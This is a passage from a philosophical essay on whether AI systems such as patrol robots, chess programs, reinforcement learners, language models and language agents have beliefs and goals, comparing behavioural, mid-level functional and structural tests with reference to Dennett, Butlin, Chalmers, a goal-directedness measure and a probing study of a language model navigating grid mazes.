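The other possibility is more like the story of Lin, the Cantonese speaker who has beliefs of her own even though Tex helps to run her program. A character in a language model could have beliefs in the same sense, but only if the model had states that respond to what the astronomer learns in the story, combine with what he wants, and guide what he does next. Generating each of his lines afresh from general knowledge of the period would not be enough.

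We could look for such states by the same methods as before. Suppose the narrator of a story knows that a bridge is safe, while the astronomer has heard that it has collapsed. A researcher could search for activity that marks the bridge as collapsed for the astronomer, and change it. If the astronomer then crosses the bridge instead of going the long way round, while the narrator's descriptions stay the same, the state plays part of a belief's role in the astronomer's life. But a careful novelist might keep track of what her characters believe in much the same way, so the test would have to cover much more of the astronomer's thinking before we said that he believed anything himself.

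Smolin and Wilder mention that a belief might belong to a persona, but their experiment compares only models and conversations. One could extend their method by inferring z from some of a persona's answers and checking whether z predicts the rest better than answers the model gives without the persona.

Characters also make it harder to find how a model represents truth. In most of the text that researchers use to train a probe, what is true matches what the writer believes. A probe that seems to find the model's beliefs could therefore be finding the model's representation of the writer's beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein raise a similar problem with sentences that are true and most Westerners believe. Truth and the writer's beliefs would differ in text by people who are sincere but mistaken, and the astronomer could provide plenty of it.

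## Which internal roles make a state a goal?

If the patrol robot is in bay 3, a belief that it is in bay 5 should change to fit the facts, while a goal of being in bay 5 should make the robot move there. Stalnaker defines wanting something as being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. This is a version of what Chalmers calls the belief-desire-action principle. Chalmers thinks the principle is plausibly part of what believing and desiring are, so he expects AI systems to follow some version of it even if the rest of their psychology is nothing like ours.

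A single success isn't enough, though. A toy that always rolls two bays to the right would also get from bay 3 to bay 5, but it would end up in the wrong place if someone started it in bay 2 or pushed it back halfway. A system with a goal keeps that goal but changes its means when circumstances change. *Agency from a causal perspective* likewise treats adaptation as the most important feature of goal-directed agents, which do things for reasons.

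### Changing the belief and changing the goal

When a technician changes the charger register in the register controller from 2 to 4, a robot with a low battery heads for bay 4. If it starts in bay 3 and the charger is in bay 2, it finds bay 4 empty, tries bay 5, then sets off for bay 1 and comes across the charger on the way. The change makes its route much longer, but the robot is looking for the charger throughout.

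Now suppose the battery is full and the robot is in bay 3 on its way to bay 5. Changing the charger register does not affect its moves for now. If the technician changes the target register from 5 to 1, the robot turns round and goes to bay 1. Nothing it sees on the way will correct the new number, because not being in bay 1 yet is no evidence against a target of 1. The change to the charger register affected how the robot pursued its aim, while the change to the target register gave it a different aim.

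The second change would have no effect if the battery were low, because the controller would copy the charger register over the technician's number before the robot moved. While the battery is low, the number in the target register may go from 2 to 3 to 4 as one bay after another turns out to be empty, but the aim throughout is to recharge. The target register stores only the means to that aim, and no register stores the aim itself. The aim depends on the rule that copies the charger register into the target register, so the technician would have to rewrite that rule to give the robot a different aim.

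### Must a goal be written down?

Dennett gave the best-known example of an unwritten goal in a review of Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*. A chess programmer had remarked that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark helped predict how the program would play, but nothing in the program represented getting the queen out early. The tendency resulted from many other states and rules.

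Suppose a chess program scores positions partly by how many squares its pieces can reach. The queen can't move at the start of a game, but it could reach 27 squares from the middle of an empty board, so bringing it out tends to raise the score. Dennett thinks we can correctly say that such a program thinks it should get its queen out early, even if nothing in the program appears to represent this. A representationalist has to deny that the program has this attitude or find a representation of it that others have missed.

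We could ask whether the program moves another pawn to make room for its queen when a pawn blocks the queen's usual way out. We could also ask whether it would still bring the queen out early if the rules let the queen move only one square at a time. Given the scoring system above, it probably wouldn't, which suggests that it was pursuing mobility all along. Getting the queen out could still have been a goal, since people also give up a means that no longer serves its end. Someone who wants to catch the 8:15 bus to work stops wanting to when she hears that the office is closed. But until then, she will walk to another stop if the road to her usual one is blocked. If the program just picks whichever move scores best and never takes steps to free the queen, then "wants to get its queen out early" describes a pattern in its moves, and no state plays the role of that goal.

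The robot's aim of recharging is a better candidate for a goal. It is not written down either, but a single rule produces the behaviour every time, and changing that rule would change what the robot does after a vast number of histories. A mid-level account can therefore allow implicit goals, as long as the behaviour has a common source inside the system.

### Goals that come from learning

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that a system has goals because of how it learned. This position lies between requiring a stored goal and requiring only the right behaviour. A heart has a function, which it can perform well or badly, but it has no goals, so Butlin asks what must be added to a function to make it a goal.

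Butlin starts from Dretske's theory of agency, which has three conditions. Some internal state of the system is correlated with a feature of its environment, the system learns to produce a certain output when it is in that state, and it learns this partly because of the correlation. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets all three, but so does AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Training connects the patterns of activity correlated with pictures of pandas to the output "panda", and the connection forms because of that correlation. Butlin concludes that the conditions are too weak, because AlexNet is not pursuing anything when it labels a panda.

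AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the trainer supplies the correct output for each input and the system's output has no effect on what it sees next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a reward, and its action affects the situation it faces next. Butlin's example is a system that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. It estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, which is the total reward it can expect to follow. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

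R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose we trained a patrol robot this way, with a reward of 1 for reaching a charger in bay 5, γ = 0.9 and all estimates starting at 0. Each adjustment changes an estimate by half the error. On the first trip from bay 3, moving right to bay 4 earns nothing, and the error is 0. Moving right again earns 1, so the estimate for that move rises to 0.5. On the second trip, the first move still earns nothing, but the error is now 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so the estimate for that move rises to 0.225. The robot comes to favour moving right in bay 3 because of what that makes possible later. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour, and he thinks systems that can learn it are agents with goals.

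On this view, a system can have a goal without storing it as a goal. If a chess program learned to bring its queen out early because games in which it did so went well, its behaviour would be instrumental, whatever form the learning took inside. If its programmers had worked out the strategy for it, the program would be a much weaker candidate. For this reason, the register controller seems to have no goals on Butlin's account. The network controller, which learned by copying recorded moves, has none either, and the same is true of a language model trained only to predict the next word of existing texts. The model's outputs can affect its later inputs when someone uses it, but those effects played no part in its training. Many models are now also trained by reinforcement learning, and they would be a different case under Butlin's argument.

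On Butlin's account, two networks with the same weights could differ in whether they have goals, because one learned from rewards and the other by imitation. Accounts that require purposes face the same problem, since they deny beliefs to a register controller that came together by accident. Butlin can reply, as Lycan might, that the history explains what the behaviour is for. But an engineer who can examine the weights doesn't need the history to predict what the robot will do when someone moves the charger.

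We also may not be able to tell from a system's history which goal it has. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* recommends the neutral word "policy" for a network trained with rewards, because calling it an agent assumes what we should be trying to find out. Butlin argues for calling it an agent, but his argument doesn't show that every such network pursues the reward its trainers had in mind. If a robot learned in a corridor where the charger was always in bay 5, its goal might be to reach the charger or to reach bay 5.

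Others require more than learning from rewards. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin distinguishes minimal agency from a form he thinks we may reasonably call action for reasons, which he attributes to systems that use a model of their environment to search through possible futures. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats a similar ability as the essential property of all agency, the ability to model how things would turn out if one acted differently. The register controller has neither ability, since it only compares two numbers.

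### A number for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a measurement. The idea is that a system is goal-directed to the extent that we predict its behaviour better by supposing that it pursues a certain goal. Their example is a mouse with cheese on its left or its right. A utility function U gives the mouse +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For every average score the mouse could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves it. This yields predictions for good, mediocre and hopeless cheese-seekers while assuming as little else about them as possible. They then take whichever of these policies predicts the mouse best and compare it with the prediction that all moves are equally likely:

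MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( log π′(d | s) − log(1/k) ) ].

Here π is the mouse's actual policy, π′ is one of the predicting policies, d is a decision, s is the information d depends on, and k is the number of options. The sum runs over all decisions, and E_π is the average when the mouse follows π. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best predictor also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so with natural logarithms its average score is

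0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

A coin toss scores log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that wandered at random would score 0. The patrol robot has three options, so it could score up to log 3 ≈ 1.10 for each move.

A mouse that moved away from the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they are measuring how unlikely the result is to be an accident, though they mention that one could add a minus sign. Multiplying the utilities by ten doesn't change the score, and a system always scores 0 for outcomes it can't affect. Easier goals tend to score lower. When the researchers enlarged the goal area in a small grid from one square to four, the best policy's score fell because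 more policies would have done well anyway.

They also prove that if a system's decisions affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. For example, if the patrol robot affects its battery level only by being at the charger or away from it, it must score at least as high for being at the charger as for having a full battery, so we can't tell from the measure which of the two it wants for its own sake.

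The score depends heavily on which outcomes are considered. With enough freedom in choosing the utility function, any system that always responds in the same way to the same input gets the maximum score for wanting to produce exactly the outputs it produces. It would therefore be pointless to measure how strongly a language model aims to write the text it writes. A system could also be pursuing something that nobody thought to measure. MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as evidence about goals, and say that a low score need not mean that the system has none.

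Like any behavioural test, the measure does not distinguish between the three patrol controllers, so we can use it to decide where to look for a goal but not to determine what produces the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that working out a network's algorithm could have advantages, since it might reveal which outcomes matter to the system and whether they would still matter in new conditions. They considered such methods less practical at the time.

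### What behaviour leaves open

Suppose the charger is in bay 4 and the robot, with a low battery, drives to bay 2. It may want to recharge and mistakenly believe the charger is there. It may know where the charger is but want to be in bay 2 for some other reason. Or it may be avoiding bay 4. Each pair of belief and goal fits the move equally well, because we can make up for a change in one by changing the other.

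Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The limits of predicting agents from behaviour* that such inferences have strict limits. Summarising the result in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute one limit to differences between the agent's model of the world and the world itself, and another to changes in conditions. The patrol robot illustrates both. An observer who assumes that the robot knows where the charger is will misread the trip to bay 2. An observer who has only seen it drive to a charger in bay 5 can't tell what it will do when the charger is somewhere else.

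More observation helps, especially if we can arrange the situations ourselves. If bay 2 is empty, a robot that wants to recharge will move on, and one that wants to be in bay 2 will stay. Arghal and colleagues cite work by Amin and Singh showing that such experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal. But the agent has to see everything relevant, pursue its goal optimally and behave consistently in new environments, and the observer has to be able to design those environments. Arghal and colleagues think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents based on language models, so they also look inside one.

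### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. At each step it received a square grid as text, with symbols for the walls, its position and the goal, and chose one of four moves. Its instructions were to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares on a side and ranged from completely open to maze-like. There were ten grids for each combination of size and wall density, and the model attempted each grid ten times.

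The share of the model's moves that were optimal fell from 97% in grids with 7 squares a side to 79% in grids with 15. Walls made more difference, as all of its moves were optimal in open grids but only 67% were in the most maze-like ones. The researchers also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes call for different moves but leave the task equally hard, and none made a significant difference. This is some evidence that the model pursues the goal square and adjusts its moves to reach it, rather than favouring certain directions.

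They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. In a third set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key.

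If the model had no preference between the two paths, we would expect it to collect the key in about half of the runs, so 67.3% suggests a moderate attraction to the key. But Arghal and colleagues don't report how often the model took the same path when there was no key, so part of the difference could come from a preference for that side of the grid. They suspect that the model associates keys with making progress in games and doesn't always suppress the association. The key would then be rather like the chess program's queen, because its pull isn't written anywhere, whereas the instructions state the aim of reaching the goal square. The pull is also weak, since the model usually leaves the key alone when fetching it would require a detour.

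### What the probes recovered

To find out what the model represents, the researchers trained probes on its activity just before and just after it reasoned about a move. One kind of probe took this activity and a cell's coordinates as input, and classified the cell as containing the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. Another estimated the length of the shortest route to the goal. A third predicted up to ten of the model's coming moves all at once, so that its prediction of one move couldn't inform the next.

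| What the probe had to find | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of a cell | about 75% right | about 60% right |
| Distance to the goal | off by 3.2 steps on average | off by 2.7 steps on average |
| Next move | 41.5% right | 66.5% right |
| Next five moves, all correct | 7.3% | lower |

The maps were blurry. The probe placed the agent and the goal in roughly the right area, less than two steps off on average even in the largest grids, but it often marked several neighbouring cells as the goal and was poor at locating walls. A linear probe got only 39% of cells right, while the more complex one got 76%, so using only linear probes would have missed most of this. The plan results are well above random guessing, which would get five moves right about once in a thousand attempts, but that is a low standard because routes through open spaces often repeat the same move.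 As expected, a probe can read the next move more easily after reasoning, because the model has usually selected it by then.

Arghal and colleagues next asked whether the model's mistakes were sensible given its own view of the grid. They worked out the best moves on the map that the probe had recovered, and found that 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on that map. This is the right kind of question, because a system can fail to reach its goal while acting reasonably on false beliefs. But the result is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the four directions are often equally good, so many mistakes would count as right even on an unrelated map. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better overall than they fitted the recovered map, which would be odd if the map accurately recorded what the model believed.

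The researchers suggest that reducing a blurry map to one position for the agent and one for the goal loses information. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But allowing more positions also gives each move more ways to count as correct.

This is evidence that one can decode a map, a distance and a plan from the model's activity. To test whether the model uses them, the researchers copied activity from a run on one grid into a run on another, where the agent or the goal square was in a different place. They chose pairs of grids that had no best move in common. In 456 attempts, copying the activity of a single layer never changed the model's move, even at the points where the probes had worked. Copying the activity of all the layers did change it, but according to the paper's main text, only at the symbols for the grid or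 immediately before the model gave its answer.

These results don't establish that the model uses what the probes found. Replacing the activity for the grid in every layer is much like showing the model a different grid, and we already knew that it responds to the grid. The model may still use the map even though the single-layer changes failed, because the same information may be available in many layers. Arghal and colleagues accept that establishing a causal link remains an open problem. The Othello researchers got further, since altering what their probe decoded changed the network's moves to match.

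The map probe also doesn't find a goal. A state that marks the goal square in the top right corner is at best a belief about where that square is, since a model that had to avoid the square would need the same state. Chalmers says that probing applies to belief-like attitudes but doesn't obviously extend to goals, because we would need independent information about the system's goals to train the probe. In a maze, we can at least vary the instructions. We could show the model the same grid twice, telling it once to go to the goal square and once to go to the key, and look for activity that differs while the map stays the same. If swapping that activity sent the model to the key without moving anything on the map, and did so in grids that require quite different routes, the activity would have the same role as the target register in the robot.

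### Do goals lie in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score for it reflects only how well a system fits the model we have chosen for it.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections to behavioural methods are about special cases. If there is no cheese in the grid, every strategy is equally good, and a determined search looks the same as aimless wandering. A stone that craved cheese would behave like one that didn't. And if a black hole pulls the mouse in whichever way it goes, we can't tell whether it wanted to be there. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives 0 when behaviour makes no difference to the outcome. That is reasonable for a measure of evidence, and we can often get more evidence by changing the situation. If we put cheese in the empty grid,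 a hungry mouse will get it, whereas the stone will do nothing. Rajcic and Søgaard also mention a method by Everitt and colleagues that first measures what a system can do and then compares its behaviour with the best it could do given those abilities. They accept that, in theory, this could distinguish lacking a goal from being unable to reach it.

Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat? Would it still want the cheese if it could eat it only tomorrow? Any description of a goal can be made slightly more detailed and still fit the same behaviour, and no finite number of experiments will rule out all the alternatives. But people's goals are no more precise. Someone who wants a coffee may never have considered whether a decaffeinated one would do, and we don't conclude that she has no goal. Experiments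 can narrow down what the mouse wants as far as there is an answer.

Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that real agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out. This seriously limits the practical use of a measure that compares behaviour with the best possible strategy. But it gives us little reason to think that the mice have no goals, and Rajcic and Søgaard say that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

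Rajcic and Søgaard appeal to multiple realisability to argue against methods that look inside a system, since a probe that learns what a goal looks like in some systems may fail in others. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but these did no better than guessing. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded.

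The experiment doesn't support such a general conclusion. A network's weights determine how it responds to every input, so if the two groups of networks responded differently to the same data, their weights must have differed, even if the classifiers couldn't detect how. Rajcic and Søgaard admit that the classifiers may partly explain the result. On Butlin's account, the networks are also poor examples, since a network that only sorts data has no goals to find. Functionalists also never expected a goal to look the same in every system. They can look for whatever plays the goal's role in a particular system and confirm it by intervening, as the technician does with the target register.

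Another objection is that a goal may depend on things outside the system. A mouse could be searching for cheese while representing it only as something yellow, so no probe of its brain would find "cheese". Chalmers replies to this sort of objection that we can either include the relevant facts about the environment when we interpret the system, or settle for a description that depends only on what is inside it, such as "the yellow thing around here". Either would be enough to predict where the mouse will go.

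Rajcic and Søgaard also cite a study of mice by El-Gaby and colleagues (2024), which found brain activity that tracked the animals' progress through a task rather than the goal itself. They take this to suggest that an animal can behave in a goal-directed way without representing its goal. If so, it counts against accounts that require a stored goal, but much less against accounts that allow implicit goals. A state that tracks progress, together with whatever turns it into the next step, might play the same role as the copying rule in the robot.

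Rajcic and Søgaard are right that someone has to choose which variables to measure and how finely to describe them, for internal states as well as behaviour. But once we have chosen, it is not up to us whether changing the target register sends the robot to another bay. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations of many agents, where we can see, without attributing any mental states, whether it persists under pressure. We could learn a good deal from such simulations about how a system will behave once people use it, but they are still behavioural tests.

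## Where do the three kinds of test disagree?

Even when we know what a system does and what happens inside it, whether we attribute beliefs and goals to it depends on which test we use. The table below shows the results of applying one version of each test to nine systems.

Under the behavioural test, which Dennett (1981) defends in *True Believers*, a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts what it does. Under the mid-level account, a state is a belief if evidence changes it, it works together with a goal that could change separately, and it can contribute to many different actions and further conclusions. A state with only one use is "thin", meaning belief-like but short of belief. A goal is whatever gives a system's varied actions a common aim and, when it changes, redirects them. The structural test requires human psychology, as psychofunctionalists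 do. A test that required neurons or living tissue would give "neither" in every row.

| System | Behavioural test | Mid-level account | Structural test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table controller | Both: it drives as a charger-seeking robot would | Neither: its moves have no common source | Neither: it only matches records |
| Register controller | Both: same moves | Thin belief, simple goal: one number and one rule guide every trip to the charger | Neither: two registers are not a human memory |
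| Network controller | Both: same moves | Unknown: nobody has looked inside | Neither: nothing suggests human processes |
| Thermostat | Both, barely: "it wants the room warmer" predicts it | Thin at most: one reading with one use | Neither: it has no psychology to compare |
| Chess program that searches | Both: it avoids moves that lose pieces | Both, within chess: board and aim can change separately | Neither: people don't search this way |
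| Reward learner without a model | Both: it seeks reward | No belief, and a goal only while it learns: facts and rewards are mixed in one number | Neither, though it learns values as people do |
| Reward learner with a model | Both: it also adapts to news | Both, within its task: it stores facts and rewards separately | Neither, though it also plans as people do |
| Language model alone | Belief where its answers are stable; goals doubtful | Belief in part; goals an open question | Neither: its states lack the human profile |
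| Language agent | Both: it pursues projects for days | Both, if its stored sentences really guide it | Probably neither: its parts are unlike ours |

The first three rows show most clearly that systems can behave the same way but be organised differently. The most surprising consequence is in the fourth row. The table controller ranks above a thermostat on a behavioural test because its behaviour is much more complicated, but it ranks below the thermostat on the mid-level account.

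### Half a dozen beliefs about the boiler

A thermostat is about the simplest thing that anyone has seriously credited with beliefs. Dennett grants it about half a dozen, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and fewer desires, but he then takes most of this back. The same control unit, attached to a different sensor and switch, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. So the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. It can believe only that something is too F or too G, and that belief is about a particular boiler only because someone connected the thermostat to it.

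Dennett next imagines improving the thermostat. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is probably cold in December. It buys fuel from the cheapest dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition gives its internal states more functions and makes it harder to imagine the device running a train instead. Eventually we say that it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room, though Dennett thinks there is no magic moment at which this becomes true.

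Dennett's test excludes some things. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but this doesn't help us predict anything, since we already knew the lectern would stay put. Beliefs and desires also add little for a simple thermostat, since an engineer can predict its behaviour perfectly well from its wiring. But Dennett doesn't want belief to depend on how clever the observer is. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. They would still miss something real, namely that countless other movements of fingers and vocal cords would have placed the same order for shares.

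A purely physical explanation of a thermostat misses very little of this kind of pattern. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives the contrasting example of an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers all of this behaviour and nothing else, so "it wants food" groups together events that physiology would not. In a simple thermostat, one physical explanation covers every case: a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch. Adding that the thermostat wants the room to be warmer doesn't group together any events that this explanation leaves separate.

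Chalmers gives the thermostat a lower status than Dennett does, but assigns it more definite contents. He says it may not have propositional attitudes in the ordinary sense, but it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. He calls these "generalized" propositional attitudes. The category also includes the map-like states of a mouse, which can be right or wrong about the world without being built like sentences. With this term, researchers can describe a machine's models and goals without first settling whether it has a mind.

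A simple thermostat may not represent 60 degrees in particular. Its strip bends further at 60 degrees than at 65, so it carries information about which temperature it is. But if the dial is at 70, the thermostat turns the boiler on in both cases, so its use of that information supports only the content "too cold". Chalmers acknowledges that it takes work to define the conditions for such attitudes and to say what they explain.

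The thermostat has something like a separate belief and goal. Opening a window affects the strip but not the dial, and turning the dial affects the setting but not the temperature reading. But the thermostat can use the reading only to control the heating. It can't combine the reading with the information that the family is away, or infer that the pipes may freeze. So on a mid-level account that requires states to combine flexibly, neither the thermostat nor the register controller has beliefs.

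Dennett's improved thermostat would pass, because his additions are what this account requires. He says that his apparently shallow criterion severely constrains what a genuine believer is like inside. The disagreement is about why the inside matters. Dennett thinks that once we find a system predictable as a rational agent, we try to interpret some of its internal states as representations. On a mid-level account, the system has no beliefs unless those states are there. If an impossibly large table controlled the improved thermostat, only Dennett could still call it a believer.

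### Chess programs and reward learners

A chess program that searches works out where each possible line of play would lead, scores the resulting positions and chooses a move based on the scores. Dennett says it won't take your knight because it knows that would lead to losing its rook, which it doesn't want. Usually only perhaps half a dozen of the legal moves are worth considering, so thinking of the program this way narrows down what it might do a good deal.

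We reach a similar verdict by looking inside the program. Suppose a programmer reverses the scoring, so that the program treats being checkmated as the best result. It will try to lose, but it will represent the board and work out the consequences of moves just as before. If she instead changes the stored position of a bishop, the program will still try to win, but on the basis of a false picture of the board. The program also uses the same representation of the board to attack, defend and sacrifice, whereas the thermostat's reading has no such range of uses.

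*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) describes a chess computer's "beliefs" as confined to the game, while a language model has belief-like states on nearly every subject that people can put into words, and can combine them to reach new conclusions. Any scientific category that covered both people and chess computers might then be too broad to be useful, which is a reason to be less generous in attributing beliefs to chess computers. The category may be too broad, but a person who knew nothing except chess would still know where the bishop was, so being limited to one subject doesn't rule out having beliefs.

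Reward learners show why it matters that facts and goals can change separately. Suppose a robot has learned, without any model of the corridor, to reach a charger that was always in bay 5. After long training, its estimate of the value of moving right from bay 4 is 1. The staff then move the charger to bay 1. The next trip to bay 5 brings no reward, so if each adjustment corrects half the error, the estimate falls to 0.5, and after another such trip to 0.25. The estimates for the earlier bays are still too high. A technician could not simply correct the charger's location, because the controller doesn't store it, and each estimate combines how things are with how much they are worth.

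A learner with a model stores where each move leads separately from which outcomes earn a reward. Once it registers that the charger is in bay 1, it can work out the new route without another trip. The two robots may behave identically on days when the charger is in bay 5, but a behavioural test that included the day of the move would reveal the difference. Behavioural and mid-level tests often agree when the behavioural test covers enough situations. They disagree about systems like the table controller, which get every possible situation right but in the wrong way.

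### Why a language model alone is a harder case

Goldstein and Levinstein observe that nearly every theory explains belief and desire by some combination of inner representations and dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models' outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals. The way models play games suggests that the outputs may be stable enough, but the data are not decisive. Goldstein and Levinstein also ask about representation mainly in the model, and about action mainly in the chatbot built on it.

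Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt the first half of this evidence. They argue that methods that match a model's internal features or circuits to beliefs and desires are too fragile and risk addressing the question at the wrong level of analysis. The probes that failed on sentences containing "not" illustrate this fragility well. But testing the probes on new sentences exposed the failure, so researchers may need to test them more widely rather than stop studying models' internals.

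### Beliefs in a text file

Language agents seem to avoid this difficulty, because anyone can read their memory. In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that most leading theories of belief and desire allow such agents to have both. Their main example is the Smallville agents from 2023, which ran on a version of GPT-3.5. The best candidate for an agent's belief is a sentence in its memory file, and the best candidate for a desire is a sentence there of the form "You desire that P".

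Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then apply each theory to the agents. If desires are dispositions to act, the agent that planned a Valentine's Day party wanted to hold it, because it did what would bring the party about if its beliefs were true. Interpretationists will agree, since little besides the party connects the agent's many conversations that day. Fodor required beliefs and desires to be states that can be true or false, have causal powers, and mostly obey the generalisations of everyday psychology. The agents' sentences seem to meet all three conditions, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say the agents have a language of thought, which is English. Lewis's functionalism gives the same result almost directly, because the program's designers gave the sentences the roles that common sense assigns to beliefs and desires.

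Theories that involve experience give less support to attributing beliefs and desires to computers. On Schwitzgebel's view, an agent that felt nothing would be at best a borderline believer. If desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure in it, such an agent would also have no desires.

These theories don't provide independent support, because Fodor's and Lewis's both depend on the stored sentences guiding the agent. If the sentences don't guide it, neither theory supports the attribution.

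Psychofunctionalists may refuse to attribute beliefs to the agent even if the sentences do guide it, since its parts are so unlike a human's. For example, on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, beliefs form automatically, grow stronger with repetition, and make people uncomfortable when evidence goes against them. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* says language models are unlikely to have these features. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) calls the underlying difficulty the specificity problem, which is that a feature may be common to all human beliefs without being part of what makes them beliefs.

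An engineer could attach a number to every sentence in a Smallville agent's memory and raise that number whenever the program retrieved the sentence. The program would give more weight to sentences with higher numbers, so the agent's beliefs would grow stronger with repetition. This might make the agent more like us, but it is hard to see why the agent would need this feature to have beliefs at all.

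### Does the text play the role or only describe it?

A biographer's notes may contain the sentence "She wants to give a party". That sentence only describes a desire, since destroying the notes wouldn't stop her from giving the party. A label in a computer's memory could likewise describe a desire without affecting what the computer does. When Anthropic had a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a vending machine business, Claudius announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* cites this as a case in which a self-described mental state has no connection with anything the system can do. Claudius described an intention, but nothing in it could function as an intention to put on a blazer.

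We can find out which kind of sentence a Smallville agent has by editing it. Suppose a researcher changes the party's start time in the agent's memory from five to seven. If the agent then invites people for seven, corrects a neighbour who says five, and finishes the decorations by half past six, the sentence functions as a belief. If the agent keeps saying five, perhaps because the time also appears in an old plan, the edited sentence was not guiding it.

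Labels work differently in a language agent than in the patrol robot. If an engineer renamed the robot's target register "lunch", the robot would drive exactly as before. But a language agent's model reads the words "You desire that", so replacing them with "You believe that" might leave an agent that expects a party and does nothing to organise it. The label would then help give the sentence its role, but only because the model responds to the word "desire" in the right way.

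For the same reason, the sentence can't be the whole belief. To a program that couldn't process English, it would be just a string of characters. Dennett warned in 1981 against treating beliefs as sentences stored in the head. In his view, language makes our beliefs and desires look more exact than they are, as when a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many. The memory file makes some of an agent's beliefs easy to read, but much of what the agent goes by isn't in it. For example, the file doesn't need to include the fact that guests can't come to a party they haven't heard about, because the model supplies this from its weights.

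Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also raise the problem of why, if the Smallville agents have beliefs, fictional characters don't. A novelist might invent characters with detailed beliefs and desires, and then write the book by working out what each of them would do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a marionette could have dispositions as complex as we like, but it has no beliefs because the explanation of each of its movements includes a puppeteer's mental states about that movement. They think the same is true of the novelist's characters and of companies. If Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer has to file the papers, and she does so because of what she believes about Microsoft's actions.

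This condition may exclude more than they want. A Smallville agent acts as it does because a language model processed its description and generated its next action. If the model has beliefs about what the character would do, it closely resembles the novelist, and the agent resembles a marionette.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that the model is part of the agent, like a cerebral cortex, whereas a puppeteer is not part of the puppet. People also think about their own actions without becoming puppets. But the same model may run every resident of Smallville, and no one's cortex runs more than one person. The answer is more convincing if the stored sentences and the model form a system that keeps correcting its beliefs and pursuing its projects, and less convincing if the model generates a plausible next scene each time. The editing experiment would give some evidence about which of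 these is happening, but, as with the medieval astronomer, it would not be conclusive.

### "It only predicts the next word"

Some people think we can skip these tests because we already know how language models work. On their view, the models multiply matrices, or predict the next token, and so have no beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues distinguish two such arguments. One is that mental states are superfluous because the mechanism or the training already explains the behaviour. The other is that the mechanism or the training rules out mental states, for instance because the model never learned language by sharing its thoughts with a listener.

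The argument from superfluity works only if the explanations compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the explanation without mental states is better. "It multiplies matrices" usually meets neither condition. A person's neurons explain why she picked up an umbrella, but few people conclude that she had no belief about the rain. A model multiplies matrices whatever its output, so knowing this doesn't help us predict the output. But if we suppose that the model can keep track of what other people believe, we can predict that it will pass further tests of that ability.

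Next-token prediction has the same problem, because it includes many different tasks. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =", for example, means doing a sum. The argument from exclusion requires proof that the model lacks something and that belief or understanding depends on it, and both claims are usually controversial. Grzankowski and colleagues claim only that debunking arguments are harder to make than people often think, not that they can never succeed.

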